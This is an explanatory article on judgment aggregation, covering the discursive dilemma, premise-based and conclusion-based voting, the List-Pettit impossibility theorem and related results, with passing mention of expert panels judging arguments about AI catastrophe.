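# Premise-based and conclusion-based aggregation: the discursive dilemma in expert panels

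## How a panel can accept every premise and reject the conclusion

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group, such as a court with several judges, a board, a review committee or a panel of scientific experts, can turn its members' yes-or-no judgments into a group judgment. Majority voting works for a single question, but voting on each question separately can fail when the questions form an argument, in which some claims (the premises) settle another (the conclusion). A panel may accept every premise by majority and still reject the conclusion by majority, even though no member contradicts themselves. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars, who identified it earlier, call it the doctrinal paradox. Some well-known arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are chains of disputed premises, so a panel of experts that votes on such an argument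 can face the same conflict.

The standard example is a breach-of-contract lawsuit heard by three judges. In the version from the political theorist Christian List's *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), the defendant is liable if and only if he had a contractual obligation not to do a certain thing and did it anyway. Let P be the claim that he had the obligation, Q that he did that thing, and R that he is liable. The connection rule, meaning the agreed statement of how the premises determine the conclusion, is "R if and only if P and Q".

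| | P: obligation | Q: breach | R: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 1 accepts both premises and finds the defendant liable. Judge 2 thinks that the contract bound him but that he kept to it. Judge 3 thinks that he did what the plaintiff complains of, but that no contract prohibited it. All three judges accept the connection rule, and each judge's opinion is consistent. Only the bottom row is inconsistent. It shows the result of proposition-wise majority voting, which takes a separate majority vote on each premise and on the conclusion. The majority accepts P, Q and the connection rule but rejects R, and R cannot be false if the other three are true.

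The contradiction arises because no judge belongs to all three majorities. Judges 1 and 2 accept P, judges 1 and 3 accept Q, and judges 2 and 3 reject R. Any two majorities share at least one member, and since that member is consistent, two propositions that both win a majority cannot contradict each other. An argument with a single premise ("R if and only if P") is therefore safe. Three majorities may have no member in common, so three propositions that each win a majority can be inconsistent. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves the general result that majority voting always avoids such conflicts if and only if the logical constraints on the votes can be expressed as conditions that each link at most two propositions. The judges' rule contains a condition that links three, because P and Q together imply R.

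### When the conflict occurs

List gives the exact condition. Take a panel of *n* members, and let *b* be the number who accept both premises, *p* the number who accept only P, and *q* the number who accept only Q. Proposition-wise majorities contradict each other if and only if

$$b + p > \tfrac{n}{2}, \qquad b + q > \tfrac{n}{2}, \qquad b < \tfrac{n}{2}.$$

In other words, more than half accept P, more than half accept Q, and fewer than half accept both. (An even number of members can produce ties, which List lets the panel break in whichever direction keeps it consistent.) On a panel of three, this happens only when one member accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. Larger panels can meet the condition in many more ways, and the majorities need not be narrow. Suppose that of 101 experts, 34 accept both premises, 33 only P, 33 only Q, and one neither. Then 67 accept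 P, 67 accept Q, and 67 reject R.

Strong enough agreement on the premises rules out the conflict. If *x* members accept P and *y* accept Q, at least *x + y − n* of them must accept both, so two premises that each win more than three quarters of the votes guarantee a majority for the conclusion. This threshold rises with the number of premises, to five sixths for three premises and 1 − 1/(2*k*) for *k* premises. With ten premises, each would need more than 95 per cent support for the votes on the premises alone to guarantee that most of the panel accepts the conclusion.

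With longer arguments, a panel can also accept every premise when all its members reject the conclusion. List gives the example of a three-member panel voting on three premises, all necessary for the conclusion. Each member rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three members reject the conclusion. With ten experts and ten premises in the same pattern, each premise has 90 per cent support and nobody believes the conclusion.

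How often should one expect this? List's answer is a calculation from assumed distributions of opinion, so it says nothing directly about any real panel. If each of three judges is equally likely to hold any of the four possible positions on P and Q, the chance of conflict is 6 × (1/4)³, or about 9 per cent. For large panels with the same even spread it settles near 25 per cent. The figures are very sensitive to the spread, however:

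| Chance that a member accepts both / only P / only Q / neither | 3 members | 31 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 28% | under 0.1% |

In the second row, almost every member accepts some part of the argument and most reject some part. Adding members to such a panel makes the conflict nearly certain. In the third row, most members accept the whole argument, and a larger panel is more likely to reflect this. List assumes that members judge independently and all have the same chances of holding each position, which are strong assumptions for experts who read the same papers. He also points out that the result depends on how a member's views on P and Q are correlated. If a member who gets one premise right always gets the other right too, the conflict disappears.

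### Arguments with more than one route

The contract claim is a conjunctive argument, meaning that the conclusion needs every premise. In a disjunctive argument, any one premise is enough, and a panel can reject every premise yet accept the conclusion. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described such a case in *Unpacking the Court* (1986). A convicted man appeals on the grounds that his confession was involuntary and that the jury was improperly selected. Either ground, if good, is reason to reverse the conviction.

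| | P: coerced confession | Q: improper jury selection | R: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Two judges out of three think the trial was defective, but two out of three reject each particular defect. In this disjunctive case, the conflict arises if and only if more than half of the panel reject P, more than half reject Q, and fewer than half reject both. The rule "R if P or Q, and otherwise not" is the same as "not-R if and only if not-P and not-Q", so swapping yes and no throughout turns everything about the conjunctive case, including the table of probabilities above, into its disjunctive equivalent.

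Kornhauser and Sager thought it unfair to keep this man in prison, because Judges A and B would each have reversed his conviction if sitting alone, though for different reasons. But Kornhauser and Sager granted that a court that rules on one ground at a time may develop more coherent law on issues such as coerced confessions.

### Two procedures, two verdicts

A court cannot announce the bottom row of either table, because it has to rule for one party. Two procedures avoid the contradiction. Under the premise-based procedure, the panel votes on each premise and uses the connection rule to infer the conclusion from the results. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each member reaches their own conclusion and the panel votes only on the conclusion.

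In the contract case, the premise-based procedure finds an obligation and a breach, each by two votes to one, so under the connection rule the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the same judges with the same opinions vote only on liability and reject it by two to one. In the criminal appeal, the premise-based procedure upholds the conviction because each ground fails by two votes to one, while the conclusion-based procedure overturns it by two to one.

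For a conjunctive argument, the premise-based procedure accepts every conclusion that the conclusion-based procedure accepts, and sometimes more. If a majority accepts the conclusion, those same people accept both P and Q, so each premise also has a majority. For a disjunctive argument, the conclusion-based procedure is the more permissive one. Whoever picks the procedure for a panel therefore also decides how permissive the test is, perhaps without realizing it.

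Both procedures are familiar from ordinary meetings. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), the political philosopher Philip Pettit describes a chairperson who calls for a show of hands on each consideration and derives the outcome logically from the results. He contrasts this with members who discuss the matter and then each vote on what to do. Members of either meeting would not notice anything odd, because the first takes no vote on the conclusion and the second records no reasons. After a conclusion-based vote, according to Dietrich's *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma* (2012), the group either forms no view on the premises or adopts views that fit its verdict, which may mean overruling a majority on one of them. A panel can thus be split in the way the tables show without the split appearing in its minutes, so the absence of visible contradictions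 in the records of real panels is weak evidence that the pattern is rare.

### Where the idea came from

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a similar pattern can arise in elections, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A although every voter has a consistent ranking. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, reads Condorcet as already treating a ranking as a set of propositions that a voter accepts or rejects, and as seeing that the propositions which win a majority can form an "inconsistent system". In 1952 the French scholar Guilbaud extended this idea from preferences to opinions of every kind. Grandi finds earlier versions of the discursive dilemma itself in Guilbaud's work and in a 1922 work by Vacca. Neither work started the modern discussion, and Mongin notes that the people who later built the general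 theory did not know of Guilbaud.

That discussion began with courts. In 1986 Kornhauser and Sager complained that theories of judging dealt only with a lone judge, although the most important courts sit in groups. They distinguished group votes that express preferences from those that express judgments. When three children vote between the cinema and miniature golf, they are expressing preferences, and none of them can be wrong. Three stewards who rule on whether one jockey cut off another are making judgments, so if they disagree, at least one is mistaken. Kornhauser and Sager held that courts make judgments, as the stewards do. A panel of experts on a factual question does too, so if it affirms both premises and denies the conclusion, at least one of its findings must be wrong.

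Writers on the subject usually date the doctrinal paradox to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article. Mongin calls this a mistake because the paradox first occurs in a 1992 article by Kornhauser and becomes central only in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993), the source of the contract case. He is right about the name and the definition, but the 1986 article already includes the criminal appeal, with its votes, near the end, and Kornhauser and Sager call the result "paradoxical" there. In 1993 they advised courts to confront the conflict when it arises and to hold a "metavote" on which method should decide the case. In *The Many as One* (2004), they printed the contract table again with "Y / N" as the court's combined view of liability.

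Pettit named the problem the "discursive dilemma" in 2001. He chose "discursive" because the problem can arise in any group that makes judgments based on reasons, even without legal doctrine, and "dilemma" because each solution has difficulties but there is no strict paradox. In his example, the employees who own a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious and the safety measure would work. One employee doubts the danger, another doubts the measure, and a third accepts both. As with the three judges, a majority accepts each premise, but only one person accepts the conclusion. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, adds expert committees and political assemblies to the groups that can face this problem. Experts who give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers face a related problem.

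Mongin does not consider this widening much of a discovery, since the pattern is obviously not peculiar to courts. He thinks the real change was formal. Kornhauser and Sager had defined the paradox as a disagreement between two methods of deciding a case. Pettit and List defined the dilemma as a contradiction among all the propositions the group accepts, including the connection rule. This allowed them to prove in 2002 that no voting rule meets a short list of modest requirements at once. For the cases above, both definitions apply to the same panels because, as List shows, the two procedures disagree exactly when the majorities contradict each other.

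Mongin objects that treating the connection rule as one more proposition to vote on distorts the law, where doctrine binds judges to that rule in advance. Experts, however, may well disagree about whether the premises lead to the conclusion. In an example from Dietrich, a population splits into equal thirds over whether multiculturalism is desirable, whether its being desirable would mean that the state should promote immigration, and whether the state should promote immigration. The first third accepts all three propositions. The second accepts that multiculturalism is desirable but denies that this would mean the state should promote immigration. The last accepts that link but denies that multiculturalism is desirable. Both of these groups oppose promoting immigration, so two thirds of the population accept each premise and two thirds reject the conclusion.

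## Why every aggregation rule gives something up

Majority voting on each proposition is only one way of turning members' views into a group view. A panel could demand two-thirds support instead, or unanimity, or use some rule nobody has thought of yet. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule can meet all of these requirements:

- Universal domain: members may submit any views they like, provided that each member's own set of views is complete and consistent.
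- Anonymity: members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap ballots.
- Systematicity: the panel judges every proposition by the same standard. If the same members support two propositions, the panel accepts both or rejects both, and it does so whatever the propositions are about.
- Rational output: the panel accepts every proposition or its negation, never both, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

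Majority voting meets every requirement except rational output, as do many other rules, including the perverse one of always adopting the minority's view. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) point out in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that systematicity combines neutrality and independence. Neutrality means that propositions with the same supporters get the same answer. Independence means that the group's answer on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition.

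### The proof

Suppose that a panel votes on P, on Q, on "P and Q" and on its negation, "not both P and Q". If everyone accepts the rule "R if and only if P and Q", then "P and Q" is equivalent to the conclusion R. Suppose also that the panel's aggregation rule meets all the requirements. Since it counts members equally and holds every proposition to the same standard, whether the panel accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members support it. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the panel must therefore accept both or reject both.

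Now take an odd number *n* of members, at least three. Member 1 accepts both premises, member 2 only P, and member 3 only Q. The other *n* − 3 members form pairs, and in each pair one member accepts both premises and the other accepts neither. With five members, the ballots look like this:

| | P | Q | P and Q | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
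| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 5 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Supporters | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Among the first three members, P, Q and "not both" get two votes each, and every further pair of members adds one vote to each. All three propositions therefore have 2 + (*n* − 3)/2 = (*n* + 1)/2 supporters, so the panel must accept all of them or reject all of them. If it accepts them, P and Q together imply "P and Q", which contradicts "not both". If it rejects them, it must accept "P and Q" because it has rejected "not both". But "P and Q" implies P, which it has rejected. The output is irrational in both cases, so the rule cannot exist.

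The impossibility is easier to prove for panels with an even number of members. Half the members can accept P and half can accept not-P, so the panel must accept both or neither. The problem does not depend on ties, however, and List and Pettit stress that the odd case contains none.

Changing the threshold doesn't help either. If the five members require four votes, they accept none of the propositions in the table, and not-P and not-Q also fail, with two votes each. If they require only two votes, they accept both P and not-P. Endriss and colleagues note that, among rules that use the same threshold for every proposition, only simple majority always accepts either a proposition or its negation but never both, but simple majority produces the discursive dilemma.

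### Which requirement to drop

List and Pettit regard universal domain as hardly contestable and anonymity as compelling, but admit that systematicity is more controversial. Mongin sees little in its favour except that many voting rules satisfy it. He thinks independence has a better defence, because it stops whoever sets the agenda from changing the panel's answer on one proposition by adding or removing others.

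Dropping neutrality alone can be enough. Suppose a panel accepts P, Q or R only if every member does, and otherwise accepts the negation. The output is always complete and consistent, because all members accept R exactly when all accept both P and Q. Members still count equally, and each answer depends only on the votes on that proposition. But the rule is heavily biased towards negative answers, since a single dissent is enough to reject P. In the contract case, it finds no obligation and no breach, although only one of the three judges rejects each. It also finds no liability, in agreement with two of the judges.

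This way out is unavailable if the panel also votes on the connection rule. A later result, which Mongin calls the "canonical theorem", needs independence but not neutrality. It covers any set of propositions in which one can get from each to every other by a chain of inferences, using other propositions in the set as further assumptions. Suppose that a rule for such a set satisfies independence, always adopts unanimous views and never turns against a proposition because it gains support. If its output is also rational, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed member's views always become the group's. The propositions in the contract case form such a set when the connection rule is on the ballot. It therefore matters whether a panel has settled beforehand how its premises bear on its conclusion.

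Every workable procedure gives up at least one of List and Pettit's requirements:

| Procedure | What the panel gives up |
|---|---|
| Proposition-wise majority voting | Consistency |
| Premise-based procedure | Systematicity, since the votes on R do not count |
| Conclusion-based procedure | Completeness, since the panel has no view on P or Q |
| One member decides | Anonymity |
| High threshold for every proposition | Completeness |
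| Majority voting, but only when opinions line up | Universal domain |

Distance-based rules, which select the consistent set of views closest to the members' ballots, also violate systematicity because they treat each ballot as a whole.

List and Pettit consider milder versions of letting one member decide. A chair could step in only when the votes conflict, and members could have a right of appeal. List and Pettit compare such a chair to company directors, who keep a firm's positions coherent but can face a shareholder revolt.

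A panel voting on *k* propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, can rule out contradictions by accepting only those with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. Fewer than one member in *k* then rejects any accepted proposition, so even if each dissenter rejects only one, at least one member accepts them all. With P, Q and R on the ballot, the threshold is more than two thirds. The panel of 101 experts described earlier, which accepted P, accepted Q and rejected R with 67 votes each, would fall one vote short on all three and settle none of them. With ten premises and a conclusion, the threshold rises to more than ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent.

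A high threshold can also leave a conclusion without enough votes even when the premises that imply it pass. Suppose that 70 of 100 members accept P, 70 accept Q and 40 accept both. P and Q pass, and R follows from them, but R has only 40 votes. The panel can refuse to draw the inference, or it can accept R with less support than it would require for anything else. List and Pettit show that accepting R keeps the output consistent but gives up systematicity.

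Unlike the other approaches, restricting the opinions that members may hold keeps ordinary majority voting. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes one such restriction, called unidimensional alignment. It holds if the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then in every majority, so the majority view is that person's view and is consistent. The three judges in the contract case do not fit this pattern. The votes on P and Q would put judge 1 in the middle, but only judge 1 accepts R, so the judges who reject R would stand on both sides. Discussion might bring a panel's opinions into alignment, but a panel cannot count on it, and List and Pettit cite Cass Sunstein's work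 on group polarization as a reason for doubt.

### When members give numbers

Expert panels often estimate quantities instead of voting yes or no. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the problem to these panels. In its example, three experts forecast a country's productivity (GDP per worker), number of workers and GDP. All three agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

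| | Productivity (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's GDP estimate equals their productivity estimate times their estimate of the number of workers, but this does not hold for the panel's medians or averages. Multiplying the median productivity by the median number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, the lowest estimate on the panel, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. The averages disagree because the experts who expect higher productivity expect fewer workers, and multiplying the two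 averages ignores that relationship.

To show that a more sophisticated formula would not help, Dietrich and List adapt the requirements to numbers. They keep universal domain, anonymity and consistent output. They also require independence, so that the panel's GDP figure depends only on the members' GDP figures. Pairwise neutrality replaces the equal treatment of propositions. If the panel splits into two camps, each with its own full set of estimates, swapping the camps' estimates must swap the result. Reinforcement monotonicity requires that the panel's set of estimates not change if one more member adopts it.

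No rule meets all six requirements if the problem contains a set of three or more values that cannot all be right together, but can be if any one of them is dropped. In the GDP example, productivity of 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros cannot all be right, but any two of them can. The result therefore covers most cases in which one quantity is calculated from two or more others.

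The median violates only consistency, but averaging also violates monotonicity. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but if one member then switches from 10 to 15, the average rises above 15. Dietrich and List think independence and monotonicity are the easiest requirements to question. For example, a panel estimating GDP has good reason to consider its members' views on productivity, which independence forbids. They defend both requirements on the grounds that they encourage members to report their views honestly.

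### Honest estimates and accurate ones

Under Dietrich and List's definition, a member can manipulate the panel's estimate of a quantity if it differs from the member's own estimate and the member can bring it closer by misreporting something. Averages are easy to manipulate. Expert 2 believes that GDP will be 3,393 billion euros and can raise the panel's average from about 3,016 billion to about 3,219 billion by claiming 4,000 billion. The same claim would not change the median.

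Dietrich and List prove that, if members may submit any consistent estimates, a rule that nobody can manipulate must satisfy both independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Together with their first theorem, this means that, for problems like the GDP example, every rule that meets the other four requirements can be manipulated. They add that members may not use an opportunity to manipulate, since they would also need to know roughly what the others will report and may care about telling the truth.

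The panel can restore consistency with a premise-based version of the median, in which it multiplies the median estimate of productivity by the median estimate of the number of workers. Members still cannot bring the panel's estimate of either quantity closer to their own by misreporting, but they can do so for GDP. Expert 1 believes that there will be 25 million workers and that GDP will be 2,900 billion euros. If she reports 27.36 million workers instead, her figure becomes the median, and the panel's GDP estimate rises from 2,756 billion to almost exactly 2,900 billion.

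The result also depends on which quantities the panel treats as premises. If it starts from GDP and the number of workers, it gets a GDP of 2,900 billion euros and productivity of about 111,500 euros, although the median expert puts productivity at 106,000. Dietrich and List see little difficulty in choosing premises when some variables clearly determine the others. But in the economy or the climate, variables affect one another, so there may be no clear order.

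Another way out is to use the median only when the experts' estimates are comonotonic, meaning that for any two experts, one's estimates are at least as high as the other's on every quantity. A single expert then gives the median estimate of every quantity. Experts 1 and 3 don't meet this condition, since Expert 1's estimate is higher for productivity and lower for workers.

Dietrich and List's remaining theorems concern accuracy, and here the median does well. They start from a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which about 800 people at an English fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Suppose that panel members are equally good and judge independently given the truth, and that each has a better than even chance of guessing at or above the truth and a better than even chance of guessing at or below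 it. In a large panel, more than half of the estimates will then almost certainly be at or above the truth and more than half at or below it, so the median equals the truth. As the panel grows, the chance of a correct median rises towards certainty on every question, and the chance of a contradiction falls to zero because the true answers are consistent with each other.

These assumptions are strong, as Dietrich and List acknowledge. Both chances can exceed one half only if members sometimes give the exact value, so the theorem fits grades or rounded figures better than precise measurements. Differences in ability are a minor problem, since members need only be competent on average for the chance of a correct result to approach certainty as the panel grows. Shared evidence is a bigger problem because it can mislead everyone at once.

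They therefore prove a weaker theorem, in which the experts are independent only after accounting for all their common influences, such as shared evidence and discussion. Members need only tend towards competence, meaning, for example, that they are at least as likely to be right 60 per cent of the time as 40 per cent of the time. Larger panels are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy usually levels off below certainty because some situations mislead most members.

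### How often the conflict should occur

The impossibility theorems show that every rule can fail on some set of opinions, but not how common such opinions are. If opinions are evenly spread, the 9 per cent chance of conflict that List calculated for three members rises to 22 per cent for eleven and approaches 25 per cent as the panel grows. The limit is 25 per cent because each premise has a 50 per cent chance of passing in a large, evenly divided panel, so both pass a quarter of the time. When they do, the conclusion almost always fails, because only about a quarter of the members accept it.

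Small changes in these assumptions produce very different limits:

| Chance that a member accepts both / only P / only Q / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 54% | 100% |
| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 21% | 24% | 19% | 0% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 36% | 58% | 74% | 100% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 26% | 0% |

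The limit is 100 per cent if a member is more likely than not to accept P, more likely than not to accept Q, and less likely than not to accept both. It is zero if any of these inequalities is reversed. But such small shifts hardly matter for panels of the size that usually meets in a room. With eleven members, all four rows of the table lie between 21 and 36 per cent.

List also links the conflict to competence, the probability that a member judges a given premise correctly. Suppose both premises are true and a member's judgments on them are independent. A member who is right about each premise 60 per cent of the time accepts both, and therefore the conclusion, only 36 per cent of the time. A large panel of such members will almost always have a majority for each premise and a majority against the conclusion. The same happens whenever competence on each premise is between 50 per cent and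 about 71 per cent, the square root of one half. With ten premises, the upper limit is about 93 per cent. Dietrich and List's more reassuring theorem does not cover these panels, because it assumes that members are also competent on the conclusion. If a premise is false, a large panel of competent members will reject it and the conflict disappears.

List's only real-world evidence is indirect. In a 1990 referendum in California, voters decided on three environmental proposals, accepting two and rejecting one. Fewer than 6 per cent of the voters sampled had chosen that combination. They did not vote on a conclusion, so there was no actual contradiction, but a vote on the winning package as a whole would presumably have failed.

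The chance that premise-based and conclusion-based aggregation conflict depends heavily on how each member's judgments of the two premises are correlated. In a three-member panel where each member has a 60 per cent chance of accepting each premise, the chance of conflict is about 12 per cent if the two judgments are independent. If members tend to accept or reject the premises together, so that 52 per cent accept both and 32 per cent accept neither, it falls to 2 per cent and approaches zero as the panel grows. If members tend to accept one premise and doubt the other, so that only 21 per cent accept both and 1 per cent accept neither, it rises to 19 per cent and approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows. Experts whose general optimism or pessimism affects every answer would probably be closer to the 2 per cent case, and specialists who each see the weak point in a different premise would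 be closer to the 19 per cent case.

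## The case for voting on the premises

When a panel's majorities contradict each other, the panel has to overrule one of them. Pettit argues that a group that has agreed on the relevant considerations should generally keep its majorities on the premises and overrule its majority on the conclusion. His argument is partly about accuracy, but mainly about what a group owes to the people its decisions affect.

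### Reasons that others can challenge

Pettit starts from a republican idea of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. Governments have to interfere by taxing and punishing, so citizens need protection against arbitrary decisions. Elections provide only some of that protection, because a majority or its officials can still impose their will. People must also be able to ask for the reasons behind a decision, dispute them and expect a fair hearing. Pettit thinks the same holds in workplaces and community organizations.

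A group can answer a challenge to its decision only if it has reasons of its own. Suppose the three judges in the contract case vote only on liability, and the losing plaintiff asks the court to explain its ruling. Two judges each have a reason for rejecting the claim, but the court has none, because a majority accepts each premise. Pettit calls a group like this "inherently unconversable". If the court votes on the premises instead, it can state its grounds, and anyone who shows that one of them is mistaken has a case for changing the ruling.

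Pettit compares the group to a person with three selves who is thinking of buying a Volvo. The thrifty self wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive. The ecological self doesn't want a car but thinks a Volvo is the best one, and the status-conscious self wants a car, specifically a Volvo. If the selves vote only on the purchase, the person decides against it while maintaining that a car is desirable and that a Volvo is the right one, and nobody could reason with such a person.

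Pettit argues that holding each member accountable, as judges' separate opinions might allow, is no substitute for holding the group accountable, because the group outlasts its members and many groups are too large for anyone to question everybody. He also objects that a vote on the conclusion depends on how far the majorities for the premises overlap, which is not a reason for either verdict. The defendant would be liable if the same two judges had voted for both premises, even though each premise would have received the same number of votes.

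Voting on the premises may also make members more careful. A judge who has decided that there was no obligation doesn't need to consider whether it was breached if the court will vote only on liability. Pettit adds that prejudice is easier to hide in a vote that requires no judgment on the reasons.

The argument applies only where members agree on which considerations matter. Pettit credits the legal scholar Bruce Chapman with the idea of "conceptual sequencing", in which legal doctrine determines the questions a court must settle before reaching a verdict. Appointment committees, prize juries and public bodies with a fixed brief are in a similar position. Pettit accepts that an electorate is not in this position, and that voters may have to reason individually.

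A weakness of the argument is that most members may reject the reasoning that the group gives publicly. In the contract case, only judge 1 believes that there was both an obligation and a breach. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, shows the same pattern in three of the nine votes in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a U.S. Supreme Court case about a coerced confession. He observes that only a minority of these justices infer the conclusion from the premises, so the inference occurs only at the group level. A defender of premise voting can reply that a majority supports each step and that outsiders can challenge each one. But the losing side may still feel cheated if most judges would have ruled for it.

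In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen considers whether groups should give collective public reasons for their political decisions, since a group can lack such reasons even when each member's views are consistent. He favours a deliberative procedure, arguing that it encourages members to share information and leads to the outcomes they find most acceptable.

### Consistency over time

In many groups, the members of a majority support a policy for different reasons, so there are no shared premises to vote on. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that such groups will face the dilemma anyway, because their earlier decisions will eventually imply an answer to a new question. The group must then follow those decisions, revise them or contradict them.

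One of Pettit's examples is a political party whose commitments to lower taxes and spend more in certain areas limit its other spending decisions. Suppose three people run the party and all insist on a balanced budget. They agree that the party should cut other programmes if and only if it both lowers taxes and raises health spending. They decide each question by majority vote as it comes up.

| | January: lower taxes | May: raise health spending | September: cut other programmes |
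|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By September, the party has promised lower taxes, more money for health, no cuts elsewhere and a balanced budget. No government could deliver all four. The party can accept the cuts because its earlier promises imply them, or it can keep its September vote against cuts and withdraw an earlier promise. Pettit allows either, since both restore consistency. Dietrich describes a stricter version, the sequential rule, under which a group does not vote on questions its earlier votes have settled.

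Under a sequential rule, the result depends on the order of the votes. If the party votes on the cuts first, it rejects them. If it then votes to lower taxes, it can no longer raise health spending, although two of the three members want to. If it votes on health before taxes, it cannot lower taxes. The majority on the last question always loses, so whoever sets the order decides which majority that is. Coming first does not make a vote more likely to be right, and the party may do better to reopen an earlier one.

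Kornhauser and Sager doubt that the demand for consistency favours voting on the premises. A group can try to keep its reasons or its outcomes consistent, within one decision or across many. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for example, asks judges to find the principle that best fits the outcomes of past cases, whatever reasons earlier courts gave. When premises and conclusion conflict, the group cannot be consistent in both, so wanting a group to be as coherent as a person is no reason to prefer one over the other. Kornhauser and Sager therefore ask for a separate defence of putting reasons first. Pettit's argument about challenging decisions is one, but it covers only bodies that owe people reasons.

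Pettit goes on to claim that groups that hold themselves to consistency are "institutional persons" with minds of their own. He and List developed this view in *Group Agency* (2011). In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarizes the book as arguing that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states, such as beliefs and aims, to groups, although group agency has "individualistic" foundations. A panel can want a consistent record without accepting any of this.

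### Which propositions count as premises

In Pettit's examples it is obvious which propositions are the premises. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, let the panel designate any of the propositions before it as premises, as long as the negation of every premise is also a premise. They call a rule premise-based if the panel's answer on each premise depends only on what members think of that premise, and the panel accepts every premise that all its members accept. The procedure described earlier, with majority votes on the premises, meets both conditions.

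Voting on the premises always gives a consistent result if the panel has an odd number of members and the premises meet one condition. The premises and their negations must not include any group of three or more propositions that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is removed. For the result to be complete as well, every consistent set of answers on the premises must settle all the other questions.

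The contract case shows what can go wrong. The judges' opinions stay the same throughout, and only the list of premises changes:

| Premises | What the panel accepts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and the rule | P, Q, the rule and R | It overrules the majority against R |
| P and Q | P and Q | It has no view on R or the rule |
| P, Q and R | P, Q and not-R | It must reject a rule that every judge accepts |
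| All four | P, Q, the rule and not-R | It contradicts itself |

The top row shows the usual premise-based procedure. Dietrich and Mongin do not think the choice in the second row is absurd for a court, since common-law judges sometimes revise their understanding of the law in light of a case. But such a court cannot reach a verdict from its premises alone. Dietrich and Mongin regard premises that settle everything else as the exception.

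### Who divides the question

Even if everyone agrees that a conclusion depends on two premises, they may be able to state those premises in several ways. In the contract case, instead of asking about Q, the court could ask whether the defendant broke an obligation he was under, or whether P and Q have the same truth value. Combined with P, each of these questions gives the same test for liability.

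| | P: had an obligation | Q: did the thing | Broke an obligation | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the court votes on P and Q, the defendant is liable. If it votes on P and either of the other questions, he is not, even though the judges' views are the same.

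Requiring premises to be logically independent of each other might exclude "broke an obligation", which arguably already contains the whole verdict. But it would not exclude "both or neither", because a judge can consistently accept that premise without P, or P without it. Legal practice makes "both or neither" an odd question for a court to ask, but logic alone cannot exclude it. Mongin cites work by Cariani, Pauly and Snyder showing more generally that the choice of language can influence a group's judgment.

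Splitting a premise of a conjunctive argument into two necessary parts can turn a no into a yes, but never a yes into a no, since anyone who accepts the whole accepts both parts. Suppose most of the judges reject the obligation, some because nobody made a binding offer and others because nobody accepted one. If the court votes separately on offer and acceptance, both may pass, and so may the obligation. The person who writes the ballot can therefore make a conclusion easier to reach by dividing the argument into more premises, which will matter for arguments about AI with many steps.

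If a panel keeps dividing premises until only simple propositions remain, it must decide what counts as simple. This is often unclear in expert disputes, where a claim that one specialist treats as basic may be the conclusion of a long argument for another. Dividing the premises also does not remove the logical difficulty. Dietrich and Mongin recall an earlier result of Mongin's, in which the premises are the elementary propositions. If the agenda is sufficiently interconnected, a rule that judges each of these separately and respects unanimity on every proposition must let one member dictate the outcome.

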